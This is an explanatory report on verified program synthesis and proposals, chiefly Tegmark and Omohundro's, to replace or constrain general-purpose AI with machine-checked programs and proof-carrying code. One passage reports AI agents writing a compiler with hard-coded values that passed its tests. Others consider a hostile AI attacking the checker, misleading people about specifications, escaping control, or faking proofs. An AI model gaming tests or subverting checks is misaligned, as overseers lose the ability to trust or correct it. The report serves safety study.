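# Verified program synthesis as a substitute for general-purpose AI: the claims and the obstacles

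## What verified program synthesis is

Verified program synthesis is the automatic writing of a computer program together with a mathematical proof that the program meets a formal description of its task. It grew out of logic and computer science, and has become a subject in AI safety because large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, can now write both programs and proofs. Some researchers want to use verified programs where people would otherwise rely on a general-purpose AI system. *A Benchmark for Vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025), which the physicist Max Tegmark co-wrote, calls the work "vericoding" when a language model does it.

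Every case of verified program synthesis has four parts. The specification defines in a formal language what the program must do. The program is ordinary executable code. The proof shows that the code meets the specification on every permitted input. The proof checker is separate software that accepts the proof only if each step follows from stated rules.

### The larger of two integers

Take a function f that receives two integers, x and y, and returns the larger. Hu, Breck and colleagues (2019), in *Proving Unrealizability for Syntax-Guided Synthesis*, specify it with three conditions that must hold for all x and y:

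- f(x, y) ≥ x
- f(x, y) ≥ y
- f(x, y) = x or f(x, y) = y

These conditions don't specify how to compute the answer. The third is easy to forget, but without it a program that returned |x| + |y| would pass. The program "if x > y, return x; otherwise return y" meets all three.

The proof has two cases. If x > y, the program returns x, so the three conditions become x ≥ x, x ≥ y, and "x = x or x = y". The second follows from x > y, and the other two are trivially true. Otherwise, y ≥ x and the program returns y, so the conditions become y ≥ x, y ≥ y, and "y = x or y = y". The first is already given in this case, and the other two are trivially true. Every pair of integers falls under one of these cases, so the program is correct for all of them.

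If the programmer had typed "<" instead of ">", the program would return 1 for x = 1 and y = 2, but the result must be at least 2. No valid proof would exist, so a sound checker would reject any attempted proof.

Two short cases cover infinitely many inputs because the proof reasons about the text of the program. Testing runs the program on particular inputs and looks at the results. If x and y are 64-bit integers, there are 2^128 possible pairs, about 3.4 × 10^38, and a machine that ran a billion tests a second would need some 10^22 years to try them all. Any smaller test suite leaves gaps. A program could return the right answer everywhere except at x = 48,611 and y = 90,007, and it would pass every suite that happened to omit that pair. Edsger Dijkstra drew the general conclusion in *Structured programming*: sampling cannot demonstrate correctness, and tests can reveal bugs but never their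 absence. (There is an exception for tiny input ranges. Two 8-bit integers form only 65,536 pairs, and running all of them does amount to a proof.)

The gap matters more when the code's author can see the tests. Leonardo de Moura, who created the proof assistant Lean, gives an example in *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026). AI agents at Anthropic wrote a 100,000-line C compiler containing hard-coded values that satisfied its test suite. De Moura concedes that a broader set of random tests would probably have caught this, but a sufficiently adversarial author can fit code to any fixed method of testing.

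### Preconditions and postconditions

The three conditions on f are postconditions, which must be true of the output when the program finishes. Many programs also need preconditions, which are assumptions about the input. The maximum function's only precondition is that x and y are integers.

The page *Preconditions (requires clauses)* in the guide to Verus, a verifier for the Rust programming language, gives a small function that needs a precondition. The function multiplies a number by eight by doubling it three times, storing each result as an 8-bit integer, which can hold values from −128 to 127. An input of 100 fails at the first doubling because 200 does not fit. Restricting the input to the range from −64 to 63 fixes the first doubling but not the second. Verus accepts the function only when the precondition is narrowed to −16 ≤ x < 16, which ensures that all three results fit.

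A precondition and a postcondition together work like a contract. Whoever calls the function must prove that the precondition holds, and may then rely on the postcondition. Verus rejects a call with the input 20, because 20 is outside the permitted range. The function returns 80 for the input 10, but Verus cannot confirm this until the programmer adds the postcondition "the result equals 8 times the input", because the caller may rely only on what the postcondition states. This restriction lets a verifier check a large program one function at a time, without looking inside the others.

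### Synthesis as a logical problem

Write Pre(x) for the precondition and Post(x, z) for the postcondition on an input x and an output z. To verify a given program p is to prove:

for every x, if Pre(x) then Post(x, p(x)).

Synthesis puts one more quantifier in front:

find a program p such that, for every x, if Pre(x) then Post(x, p(x)).

Verified synthesis produces such a p and a proof of the inner statement. In the running example, x is the pair of integers, Pre is always true, and Post is the conjunction of the three conditions.

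Whether a solution exists depends on the language p must be written in. Hu and colleagues restate the maximum problem in a language that has only addition, the two inputs and the constants 0 and 1. Every program in it computes a sum of the form ax + by + c. The correct answers for (0,0), (0,1) and (1,0) force c = 0, b = 1 and a = 1, so the program returns 2 for (1,1) instead of 1. These four inputs are enough to prove that the language contains no solution, but testing a proposed solution on any four inputs would not prove it correct.

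No algorithm can decide for every synthesis problem whether a solution exists. *Program Synthesis is $\Sigma_3^0$-Complete* (Kim, 2024) places this question one level above verification on a standard scale of undecidable problems. Even with a hypothetical device that settled every verification question, trying all programs in turn would find a solution if one existed but would run forever if none did. Kim's result concerns arbitrary specifications in a language with unrestricted loops, so it rules out a universal method but leaves room for methods that succeed on the problems people actually have. The dissertation *Verification and Attack Synthesis for Network Protocols* (2025) notes that the usual way around such results is to restrict the specification language and search cleverly.

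According to *Comparison of Syntactic and Semantic Representations of Programs in Neural Embeddings* (2020), the logician Alonzo Church first posed the synthesis problem in 1957, for circuits that had to satisfy given mathematical properties. Cordell Green recast it in 1969 as a problem in theorem proving, and Zohar Manna and Richard Waldinger built a full framework on that idea in the 1970s and 1980s, according to the review *From Provable Correctness to Probabilistic Generation* (2025). In their "deductive" synthesis, a system proves that a suitable output exists for every input and then extracts the program from the proof, as Waldinger (2022) describes in *Deductive Synthesis of the Unification Algorithm*. For the maximum function, the proof gives x as the output when x > y and y otherwise, and this case split becomes the "if" in the program. The approach proved hard to automate, so later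 researchers narrowed the search, for instance by having a person write a sketch with holes for the machine to fill, or by fixing a grammar of allowed programs. Language models can generate programs without many of these restrictions, but as Egolf, Zhou and Tripakis (2026) note in *Can LLMs Perform Synthesis?*, their output comes with no guarantee of correctness, so someone has to check it.

### What the synthesiser starts from

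"Program synthesis" covers methods that start from quite different inputs, and the input determines whether the resulting program can be proved correct.

Synthesis from examples begins with a few inputs and the outputs they should produce. Suppose the only example is that (0,1) should give 1. The maximum function fits, but so does x + 1, a candidate that Hu and colleagues use in their demonstration and then refute with the input (0,0). If the range of inputs is infinite, more examples would shrink the set of candidates but never reduce it to one function. Running the program is enough to prove that it reproduces the examples, but there is no statement about the remaining inputs to prove.

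An English description such as "Return the larger of two numbers" is meant to cover all inputs and is clear enough to a person, but a proof checker cannot use it because its rules apply only to formal statements. A person or a system must first translate the description into a formal specification. *Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier* (Feng, Kurin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that automates the whole process. A language model drafts the specification from an English task description, and the system checks the draft with random tests before writing a program and a proof. The paper calls this whole process "vericoding". Bursuc and colleagues use the word only for the part that starts from a finished formal specification, and this report uses their narrower sense from here on. In either sense, the proof connects the program to the formal specification but does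 not show whether that specification captures the English description.

Only a formal specification, then, can lead directly to a proof about every permitted input.

Proving existing code correct differs from writing new code with a proof. When the code already exists, the specification and the program are both fixed, and the prover has to cope with whatever the programmer wrote, including clever shortcuts and bugs. When the code is new, only the specification is fixed. In the experiments by Bursuc and colleagues, for example, the language model may rewrite the program between attempts to correct a mistake or make the proof easier. Tegmark and the AI researcher Steve Omohundro had already argued in *Provably safe systems* (2023) that, although one can write the code first and prove it afterwards, it is often better to create the two together. "Vibe coding", in which a model turns a plain-language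 request into code, produces no proof.

### Why proofs are hard to find and easy to check

The proof about the maximum function took no ingenuity. Proofs about loops are harder because a loop may run any number of times, so nobody can list all the cases. The prover needs an invariant, a statement that stays true on every pass through the loop and implies the postcondition when the loop ends.

Feng and colleagues give a program that decides whether a number n is not prime. Its specification defines a prime as a number above 1 with exactly two divisors. The program is faster than counting every divisor because it tries 2, 3, 4 and so on, and stops once the square of the candidate exceeds n. Velvet, the verifier they use, breaks the claim that the program is correct into 15 smaller statements, and automatic tools prove 14 of them. The last is a fact of number theory, that a number above 1 is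 prime exactly when it has no divisor between 2 and its square root. To prove it, a person or an AI system has to come up with the idea that if n = a × b, then a and b cannot both be larger than the square root of n, since their product would be larger than n. Checking the argument is routine once it is written out as formal steps.

Checking a proof is generally easier than finding one. A checker compares each step of a finished proof with a fixed list of rules, while a prover has to choose the steps. Ten plausible moves at each of twenty steps give 10^20 possible sequences, and real proofs are often far longer and may draw on any of the more than 210,000 theorems in Lean's mathematical library. No algorithm can determine, for every mathematical statement, whether a proof exists. The essay *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) describes how such a universal "proof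 machine" turned out to be impossible in its strongest form, and how the attempt to create one gave rise to the theory of computation.

Course notes from MIT (2026) compare a proof to a certificate in cryptography, a short object that anyone can check quickly, however much work it took to produce. For example, finding the two factors of 8,051 takes some searching, but checking that 83 × 97 = 8,051 takes one multiplication.

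The proof may come from an unreliable source. The computer scientist Martin Kleppmann argues in *Prediction* (2025) that a language model does little harm by inventing nonsense while writing a proof, because the checker rejects the attempt and the model has to try again. Tegmark and Omohundro make a similar argument about systems that might be hostile, since a proof's validity does not depend on the motives of whoever wrote it. Both arguments assume that the checker is sound.

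### Two families of tools

Dafny and Verus belong to the first family. The programmer, or the language model, writes the specification and some hints into the code, and an SMT solver does most of the proving. An SMT solver is an automatic tool that decides whether a logical formula about numbers, arrays and similar objects can be satisfied. In Dafny, which is both a programming language and a verifier, the maximum function with its specification looks like this:

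```
method Max(x: int, y: int) returns (m: int)
  ensures m >= x && m >= y
  ensures m == x || m == y
{
  if x > y { return x; } else { return y; }
}
```

The lines that begin with "ensures" are the postconditions; a precondition would begin with "requires". The tool translates the method into a query for the solver, which checks whether any integers x and y make the code return a value that violates a postcondition. If the solver proves that none do, the method is correct, and nobody has to write out the two cases by hand.

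When the method fails to verify, the code may violate the specification, or it may meet the specification but the solver can't prove this without help. Dafny's tutorial warns that these cases can be hard to tell apart.

Lean and Rocq (formerly Coq) are proof assistants. A person or an AI system builds the proof step by step. The assistant shows what remains to be proved after each step, and a small core program called the kernel checks the result. *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, from the formal methods company Galois, describes the choice between SMT-based tools and proof assistants as a trade between automation and generality. SMT solvers accept only questions in a simple logical language, and are predictable enough that Amazon runs them a billion times a day to check access rules for its storage service. Proof assistants can express practically all of mathematics, but for most of their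 history only patient experts could use them. The computer scientist Nick Benton wrote of having "rarely felt as stupid and frustrated" as in the first weeks with Coq.

Language models may shift this balance, since they can do the tedious work that puts people off. De Moura goes further and argues that proof assistants suit AI better because they report the state of the proof after every step, whereas a solver may return only a pass or fail. He also argues that proofs that depend on a solver can break when somebody updates it. De Moura has an obvious stake in Lean, and the distinction between the families is becoming less clear. Velvet, for example, is built inside Lean but sends routine statements to an SMT solver and leaves the hard ones for step-by-step proof.

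### The finished program and the general-purpose system

This process involves two very different pieces of software. The synthesiser writes the program and the proof, and the deployed program remains in use afterwards. Verus erases the specification and proof text before compilation, so the program that runs is ordinary code and is no slower for having been verified.

Today the synthesiser is usually a language model run as an agent. Such a system has at least some general agency, meaning the ability to choose its own steps towards open-ended goals across many domains. Galois gives the example of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. When a user asks why a theorem seems unprovable, the agent may write a to-do list, search the project for the right file, run Lean, read the error messages, look up documentation, and propose a repair, although the user specified none of those steps. It will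 also review code changes or design a data structure on request.

The maximum function takes two integers and returns the larger, using a procedure fixed before it runs. Much larger programs can also have a fixed function in this sense. Kleppmann's examples of verified software include an operating system kernel, a C compiler and a set of cryptographic protocols, and none of them generates new tasks for itself.

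By contrast, a general-purpose learned system is trained by adjusting billions of numbers until it performs well, and no engineer writes down the resulting procedure. Users may ask it for almost anything, so there is no single postcondition to prove it correct against. Tegmark and Omohundro expect that most powerful verified programs will not be neural networks, because the inner workings of language models look too messy for formal verification. They propose using neural networks to discover algorithms, write programs and search for proofs, then deploying the resulting programs.

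A verified program is not necessarily narrow, however, because the definition of synthesis puts no limit on what p may contain. For example, a specification might require only that a program's reply be at most 1,000 characters long. A program that passed each request to a language model and cut the answer off at 1,000 characters could be proved to meet it.

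## The proposal to deploy verified programs instead of learned systems

Tegmark and Omohundro would not settle for a language model with a length check attached. They want the language model out of the deployed product, and they think society could afford to leave it out. Tegmark (2025), in *Provably Safe AI*, a talk of a few minutes, makes the same case in brief. The argument has four premises:

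1. People need neural networks to learn how to do a task, but not to carry it out afterwards.
2. A machine-checked proof deserves trust whoever or whatever wrote it.
3. If a proof shows that a program meets a specification, the program cannot violate it.
4. Controllable tools can deliver much of what people want from advanced AI.

If all four hold, developers can keep their most powerful networks in the laboratory, use them to write programs, and release only the programs that pass the checker.

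### Learning without deployment

Tegmark and Omohundro attribute the success of neural networks to the way they learn. A network's output changes smoothly as its weights change, so a training procedure can repeatedly calculate and make small adjustments to each weight that reduce the error. Programs in a language like Python can't be improved this way, because changing one character usually breaks them. A search has to jump between separate candidates, whose number grows exponentially with program length. Smoothness no longer matters after training, when the network is just one way of organising a large parallel computation. Tegmark and Omohundro therefore expect ordinary code to run as fast, and perhaps faster, since networks do worse than older methods at some basic tasks, such as interpolating functions of a few variables.

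For the proposal to work, a learned skill must have a form orderly enough to reason about, and somebody must be able to find it. It is trivially true that the skill can be written as a program, because a trained network is already a long series of multiplications, additions and simple functions. Anyone could copy its billion weights into a Dafny file, but proving anything about the copy would be just as hard as proving it about the network.

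Tegmark (2023) gave a small example in an earlier talk, also titled *Provably Safe AI*. He and Ziming Liu trained a network to add binary numbers. An automated tool then extracted the network's learned method as Python code, which loops over the digits and carries when needed. Tegmark and Liu translated the code into Dafny and proved that it adds all numbers correctly, including those outside the training data.

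Addition is an easy case because it has an exact specification and a short algorithm that people already knew. Tegmark thinks that most of the roughly trillion parameters in a large language model store facts, and he proposes separating the facts from the algorithms and proving properties of the algorithms alone. Such a proof could show that a program looks up its facts correctly, but not that the facts are true. He also conjectures that networks will be able to export a larger share of their knowledge as they become more intelligent.

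The premise also holds only if the deployed program can stop learning. A fixed spam filter becomes less effective when spammers change their methods, and every update would need another round of export and proof.

### Trusting the proof and the program

Tegmark's favourite illustration of the second premise is a checker for Metamath, a formal language for mathematics. The checker is about 300 lines of Python and can check any proof in the standard set theory that mathematicians build on. People would have to understand the specification and the checker, but not the verified program's code or its proof.

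A proof can guarantee how a program behaves only if the checker is sound, the code that runs is the code in the proof, and the AI cannot tamper with the checker or the specification. Tegmark and Omohundro therefore let AI write the code and the proof but not the checker. Someone must also define what each instruction of the programming language does before a claim about code can be stated in set theory, and the checker's 300 lines do not include those definitions.

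The third premise is true almost by definition within mathematics. For a physical machine, it also requires that the inputs satisfy the precondition and that the hardware executes each instruction as modeled. A proof rules out harm only as the specification defines it, although Tegmark, in his 2023 talk, spoke of making harm impossible according to the laws of physics. He and Omohundro think it quite easy, for example, to specify that nobody can gain access to a computer without valid credentials, but a program that meets this specification could still admit a thief with a stolen password.

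### What tools could deliver

Tegmark supports the fourth premise with an analogy. If the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio worked out a new algorithm for flying a rocket to the space station, people would ask him to write it as code and then verify the code, rather than put him on board to steer. Tegmark believes that controllable tools could do much of what people hope for from superintelligence, including curing cancer and travelling to the stars.

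Rocket guidance suits the argument well, because engineers know the physics and can fix the task before launch. Tegmark and Omohundro list other jobs with fairly clear requirements, such as protecting private messages, cryptocurrency and critical infrastructure. (The code meant to prevent an unauthorised launch of US nuclear missiles was "00000000" for 15 years, so there is room for improvement.)

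Curing cancer is a harder example. Much of the work is research, in which each result determines the next question, and it is difficult to see what finished program would do it. A general system in the laboratory could do the research and produce a treatment or a piece of software. Society would then benefit without deploying the system to the public, but it would still depend on the system, and somebody would have to run it. The premise is most plausible where the benefit comes from a procedure that people can write once and reuse.

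### Three versions of the proposal

The most direct version replaces learned systems with code that an AI synthesises from a specification, without anyone first training a network on the task. This is the main approach in Tegmark's 2023 talk and one of two in his paper with Omohundro. It requires an AI that can state explicitly how to do the task.

In his 2023 talk, Tegmark presents export as the alternative when no AI can do that. Developers train a network on the task, then convert what it has learned into verified code. The network might write out its own knowledge, much as a physicist can express the motion of falling objects in equations, although Tegmark and Omohundro concede that this may take human-level AI. Or another AI might examine the network's weights and recover the algorithm, as in the addition example. This second approach belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the study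 of how networks compute their outputs. By 2025 export had become central to Tegmark's case. He proposed to "drop the idea" of deploying the most powerful future networks and to extract their knowledge and algorithms instead.

A weaker version leaves the learned system in use but lets it act only when it supplies a proof that the action is safe. Tegmark and Omohundro also support this version, arguing that people can demand safety proofs even from an AI whose workings nobody understands. A drone's controller might refuse any flight plan that lacks a proof that the route stays inside a permitted area. Nobody has to extract an algorithm from the network that planned the route, but every action needs its own proof, and the difficulty of proving it safe depends on the rule. Staying inside a boundary is, at least on paper, a geometric problem. Tegmark and Omohundro also want AI systems that design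 biological molecules to produce only designs that are provably safe for humans, which would require a formal model of each molecule's effects on the human body. The wider programme called guaranteed safe AI addresses this problem of modelling the world.

Only the first two versions substitute verified programs for learned systems, and they differ about what the substitute would be. In their 2023 paper, Tegmark and Omohundro imagined verified artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of intellectual work. In his 2025 talk, Tegmark spoke of tools. A specification for a tool is much easier to imagine, because an engineer can at least begin to list what a rocket controller must do, whereas a general intelligence has no fixed list of tasks.

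### Proof-carrying code

All three versions need a way to block unverified programs or actions at the point of use. Tegmark and Omohundro build on proof-carrying code, which the computer scientist George Necula developed in the late 1990s to let a computer safely run a program from an untrusted source. The receiving computer, called the host, publishes a safety policy, such as a rule that a program may read only the memory assigned to it. The sender supplies the program with a proof that it meets the policy. The host works out from the program's code what the proof must establish, checks the proof, and runs the program only if the check succeeds.

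Suppose a program reads the thirteenth byte of each network packet it inspects. The policy requires the packet to have at least 13 bytes whenever the program performs that read. If the program first checks the packet's length and skips short packets, the proof is a single line. Without that check, a 12-byte packet would violate the policy, so no valid proof exists.

The host doesn't need to know who wrote the program, or to monitor its memory use while it runs. If somebody alters the program on its way to the host, the host rejects it unless the proof is still valid for the altered program, in which case that program also obeys the policy.

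Early uses of proof-carrying code enforced modest properties, such as the correct use of data types. Tegmark and Omohundro want to extend it to far more demanding policies, and they expect AI to find proofs too complex for people to produce. The code would run on "provably compliant hardware", such as a graphics processor built to run only code with an acceptable proof. Similar hardware would control physical devices like drones, robots and DNA synthesisers. Governments would require every maker of sufficiently powerful hardware to include this check, somewhat like drug regulators requiring evidence of safety before a medicine goes on sale.

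The paper's example policies vary greatly in difficulty. A program could carry an expiry date, or a chip could refuse to work outside a certain region. A regulator could issue a steady supply of digital tokens that a processor needs to keep running, and withhold them to shut it down. These rules require trustworthy clocks and location sensors, but no analysis of what the AI computes. The paper also mentions requiring that an AGI never lies, never escapes and never invents bioweapons. Unlike a rule about the machine that enforces it, "never lies" concerns the relation between an AI's words, its beliefs and the world, and nobody has a definition of it that a checker could use. The paper proposes starting with policies that are easy to specify, since better cybersecurity would be valuable in any case.

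### The step left to humans

Tegmark and Omohundro divide the production of proof-carrying code into four steps:

1. Discover the algorithm and the knowledge it needs.
2. Write the specification.
3. Generate code that meets the specification.
4. Generate a proof that the code meets it.

People traditionally did all four steps. By 2023, machine learning had overtaken them at discovery for many tasks, including translation and image generation, though what it discovered remained inside neural networks. The paper called code and proof "the two really hard steps" and predicted that AI would take them over. Two years later, Tegmark reported success rates of up to 82% when AI did both on a set of test problems.

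They want to keep the specification in human hands, with help from AGI to make sure it includes everything desirable. That help complicates their argument, because a checker protects people from an untrustworthy AI's bad proof but not from its bad advice about the specification. If the AI persuades people that a condition is unnecessary, the checker will accept a program that exploits the omission. An AI's suggestions for extra conditions are safer, because people can read each one and the worst result may be a specification that no program can satisfy. But reading the suggestions doesn't show people whether the AI has left any out.

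### The argument from Gödel's completeness theorem

Tegmark and Omohundro call provably safe systems "the only path to controllable AGI" in the subtitle of their paper, and they begin their defence of that claim with Kurt Gödel's completeness theorem. In first-order logic, the standard logic of mathematics, the theorem guarantees that if a statement is true in every mathematical structure that fits a set of axioms, it can be proved from those axioms. Tegmark and Omohundro add that even the largest computers have only finitely many states, so if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it. They argue that a sufficiently powerful AGI may well find that way.

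This depends mainly on the computer being finite. Suppose instead that a computer with unlimited memory controls the door of a vault. It checks every possible proof in a standard axiom system for arithmetic, one by one, and opens the door only if it finds a proof that 0 = 1. If the axioms are consistent, there is no such proof and the vault stays shut forever. But by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, consistent axioms of this kind cannot prove their own consistency, so they cannot prove that the vault stays shut.

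The completeness theorem still holds, but it implies only that the vault opens in some structure that fits the axioms. That structure contains extra "numbers" beyond the ordinary ones, and the vault opens in it after a number of steps that no real computer could reach by counting.

Finite systems avoid this problem. Suppose a crossing has two traffic lights, each red or green, which must never both be green. Both lights start red. Either may then turn green, and it must turn red again before anything else happens. The crossing can reach three states: both red, only the first green, and only the second green. No permitted change leads from these states to both lights being green, which proves that the crossing is safe. If a new rule allowed the second light to turn green while the first was green, checking the reachable states would find a violation in two steps.

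This method works in principle for any system with finitely many states and fixed rules. The search must eventually stop, and it produces either a proof or a route to a forbidden state. The method also covers an intelligent adversary, provided the rules include every move the adversary could make. Tegmark and Omohundro are therefore right that, within a given finite model, any safety property that can't be proved can be violated.

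A proof that a system is safe may exist without anyone being able to find it. One kilobyte of memory has 2^8192 possible states, or about 10^2466, far too many to check one by one. Well-designed programs often have short proofs because one general statement can cover vast numbers of states, but some safe systems probably have no short proof. If every safe finite system had a proof that was reasonably short compared with the system's description, the problem classes NP and PSPACE would be equal, which most computer scientists doubt. A failed search for a proof may therefore mean that the system is unsafe, or only that its proof is too long to find.

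An adversary can't necessarily exploit every violation. Suppose a door opens only with a random 256-bit key. The statement "nobody without the key can get in" can't be proved, because a stranger might guess the key. Yet a machine that had made 10^18 guesses a second since the Big Bang would have had less than one chance in 10^41 of success. Intelligence doesn't improve the odds if the key is truly random and the lock leaks no information about it. A useful proof would show that the probability of entry stays below some limit, and Tegmark and Omohundro list proofs of such bounds among their open problems.

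Facts outside the model cause a different kind of failure. Designers usually model a chip's state as a collection of zeros and ones. Tegmark and Omohundro mention an attack that hides an extra capacitor on the chip. A rare instruction gradually charges the capacitor, which eventually opens a backdoor. Because the model omits this charge, the attack would succeed even if the proof that the chip is secure were flawless. They hope to address such cases through protected manufacturing, tamper detection and mathematical limits on the error in physical models. More generally, in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a software developer distinguishes the properties people want, the specification, the implementation and reality itself, and sees a substantial difficulty in each gap between them.

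Tegmark and Omohundro have another argument, which doesn't depend on Gödel and seems stronger. Infrastructure might be safe without a proof, but people would then have to judge its safety from evidence, which a capable adversary could manipulate or manufacture. A checked proof is much harder to fake. This is a good reason to demand proofs where they are available and to design systems so that proofs are easier to find. It doesn't show that no other path exists, since the proof's assumptions about hardware and the outside world still rest on evidence.

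### Secure program synthesis

Some researchers make a more modest case for the same technology. *Secure Program Synthesis*, a series of essays on the forum LessWrong, includes work by Quinn Dougherty and Max von Hippel, who set out a research agenda with Simon Henniger and Evan Miyazono in March 2026. In this approach, the system must generate both the program and a specification that defines what "secure" means for that program. For a payment system, the specification might require that nobody can spend the same money twice.

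Von Hippel (2026) makes an AI safety case for this approach in *The Scalable Formal Oversight Research Program*. Alignment, the effort to give AI systems the goals their developers intend, may turn out to be impossible, but people will still want code from very capable models, so they need a way to audit the code that doesn't depend on the model's intentions.

Like Tegmark's agenda, this one requires proofs that people can trust whatever their source. It does not assume that networks are dispensable after training or that tools can replace general systems, because the language model stays in use and the checker verifies only the code that the model writes.

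Von Hippel acknowledges several weaknesses in the proposal. A dangerous AI could manipulate people into acting for it, and checking its code would not prevent that. Its code might satisfy every stated property and still cause harm that nobody thought to rule out. It might also attack the checker. In addition, many tasks do not involve writing code. He thinks most of the other work depends on better specification tools, which are still missing.

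Dougherty is similarly cautious. In *Beliefs about formal methods and AI safety*, he compares a system's overall security to Swiss cheese, a stack of defences that each have holes, even if one module is very solid. *Can we secure AI with formal methods* (2025) explains why he stopped calling his newsletter "Progress in GSAI", after guaranteed safe AI. He thought "guarantee" didn't suggest Swiss cheese, and he also saw more value in relatively easy, uncontroversial work that people weren't doing by default. One candidate for such work is SSH, the software that administrators use to log in to remote computers. An AI safety researcher told Dougherty that his own survival plan relied heavily on SSH. Tegmark and Omohundro had also complained of embarrassing flaws in SSH, so the two camps agree on at least some of what to work on first.

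Some of this second camp's ambitions are larger, though. *Proofs, Not Prayers*, a short introduction to the approach, suggests that the required properties could be broad enough to encode the general values people want AI to follow. That would again raise the problem of defining "never lies".

The research could also help the systems it is meant to contain. A reader asked von Hippel whether it might make misaligned agents better at programming, and so more capable in general. He shared the concern, but he expected AI to surpass people at software engineering within two years anyway. He wanted formal methods to advance too, so that people would have some chance of keeping control.

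## How a program and its proof are produced together

Tegmark and Omohundro want AI to write both the code and the proof. Researchers automated this for small programs long before language models could help. In their best-known method, as in today's methods, one component proposes a program, another looks for a fault in it, and the fault guides the next proposal.

### Learning from counterexamples

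Counterexample-guided synthesis works with a short list of inputs, because nobody can test each candidate program on every permitted input. Hu and colleagues describe it as a loop between a generator and a verifier. The generator finds a program that is right on every input in the list, which starts empty. The verifier, typically an SMT solver, then searches for a permitted input on which the program is wrong. If it finds such a counterexample, the input goes on the list and the loop starts again. If the verifier proves that none exists, the program is correct.

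Suppose again that the goal is the maximum function, and that a program may contain only x, y and an if-then-else that compares two expressions with ≤. The generator tries shorter programs first.

1. Any program fits an empty list, so the generator proposes "return x". The verifier finds the counterexample (0,1), where this program returns 0.
2. The next candidate must return 1 for (0,1). "Return y" does, but it fails at (1,0).
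3. The generator moves on to programs with one conditional. There are 16 of them, and only two return 1 for both listed inputs: "if x ≤ y, return y; otherwise return x" and its mirror image. It proposes the first, and the verifier proves that no pair of integers violates the specification.

Two inputs were enough to eliminate every wrong program of this length. A richer language contains more wrong programs that happen to be correct on every input in the list. *Approaches for Synthesis Conjectures in an SMT Solver* (Reynolds, 2014) reports a run of the loop with 0, 1, addition and subtraction also allowed. The first two candidates and their counterexamples were the same as before. The solver then tried the constant 1, which is wrong at (2,0), then x + y, which is wrong at (1,1), and then "if x ≤ 1, return 1; otherwise return x", which is wrong at (1,2). The sixth candidate was correct, and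 the whole run took about half a second.

The search is hard because there are so many candidate programs. Even the small language without constants has 512 programs with two conditionals and about 6 × 10^16 with ten. Many are equivalent, and a good solver skips most of the duplicates, but the search still grows very quickly. A user can narrow it by supplying a tighter grammar, an approach called syntax-guided synthesis. According to *Comparison of Syntactic and Semantic Representations of Programs in Neural Embeddings*, the leading solver in the field's 2019 competition was still essentially a well-optimised exhaustive search.

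### Deriving the program from a proof

Deductive synthesis, the approach of Green, Manna and Waldinger, avoids guessing whole programs. Reynolds gives a second method that illustrates the idea on a small scale. It starts from a proof that a correct output exists for every pair of inputs.

Suppose some pair (a, b) had no right output. Then a would be a wrong output. Since a ≥ a and a is one of the two inputs, the only condition it can violate is a ≥ b, so a < b. But b would also be a wrong output, so by the same reasoning b < a. This is a contradiction, so every pair has a right output.

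The argument uses only two outputs, a and b, so the program returns x if x meets the conditions and y otherwise. This simplifies to returning x if x ≥ y and y otherwise. The solver took two steps and less than 0.05 seconds, about a tenth of the time the search took.

This shortcut works only when the specification always applies the function to the same inputs. A condition such as f(x, y) = f(y, x) relates two different calls, so the solver can't choose each output separately. Programs with loops or recursion also need a proof by induction, and the prover must find the right induction hypothesis, which is as hard as finding a loop invariant.

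Michael Fischer and Michael Rabin proved in 1974 that even for statements that mention only whole numbers and addition, the worst-case time to decide whether a statement is true grows doubly exponentially, roughly like 2^(2^n) for a statement of length n. SMT solvers are still useful because typical cases are much easier.

### Controllers that keep running

Unlike the maximum function, which receives its input once and then stops, a traffic-light controller runs indefinitely and has to respond to cars that arrive at unpredictable times. Its specification therefore describes whole histories, requiring, for example, that the two lights are never both green and that every waiting car eventually gets a green light.

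Reactive synthesis treats this problem as a game between a controller and its surroundings. At each turn the surroundings supply an input, such as a car arriving, and the controller responds. The controller wins if the resulting history, however long, satisfies the specification. The program is a strategy that wins against every possible sequence of inputs, and the analysis of the game proves that the program is correct.

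Amir Pnueli and Roni Rosner showed in 1989 that this problem also takes doubly exponential time in the worst case when the specification is in linear temporal logic, the standard language for such histories. Later researchers found a restricted form, GR(1), in which the controller must meet its guarantees only as long as its environment meets the assumptions made about it. *Parameterized Infinite-State Reactive Synthesis* (2025) contrasts the GR(1) method, which derives the system mechanically from the specification, with the trial and error of counterexample-guided search. The GR(1) method's running time grows only polynomially with the number of states, but each additional yes-or-no signal doubles that number, so a controller with 40 signals can have about a trillion states.

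### Adding a language model to the search

Symbolic methods mostly search through programs that no programmer would write, while language models write plausible programs that may be wrong. *Symbolic Synthesis with Token-Level LLM Guidance* (Egolf and Tripakis, 2026) combines the two. The search uses the model's next-token probabilities to choose which continuation of a partial program to try first, and symbolic tools discard continuations that can't succeed.

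Suppose a function must insert a number into a list, and the unfinished program already returns an empty list when given an empty one. The result has to contain the number, so every way of finishing this program is wrong, and the search rejects them all without trying each one.

The combination solved 30 of 32 tasks with Qwen2.5, a small open model that solved none on its own. The best version without a language model solved 22. A theorem prover verified 17 of the 30 programs automatically, and Egolf and Tripakis proved the other 13 correct by hand. They designed the method for models that run on modest hardware. With the largest models, researchers mostly take the simpler approach of letting the model write the whole program and proof.

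### The language-model loop

Bursuc, Ehrenborg and their co-authors used the following procedure in their vericoding experiments:

1. Give the model the formal specification, with gaps where the code and proof belong.
2. The model fills all the gaps.
3. A script inserts the answers into a clean copy of the specification, so the model cannot change the goal, and rejects known ways of faking a proof.
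4. The verifier checks the completed file.
5. If the file passes both checks, stop. Otherwise, send the file and the error messages back to the model and repeat until the attempts run out.

This loop resembles counterexample-guided synthesis, but the feedback is weaker. A counterexample permanently rules out a wrong program, whereas the model may repeat a mistake even after receiving an error message about it. The error may also be in the proof when the program is correct. If the loop fails, the failure doesn't show whether a solution exists.

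One task in the benchmark is to add two binary numbers stored as lists of digits. The precondition is that both lists contain only zeros and ones. The postcondition is that the result also contains only zeros and ones and represents the sum of the two numbers. A model could add the numbers digit by digit, as in Tegmark and Liu's example, and prove the method correct by induction.

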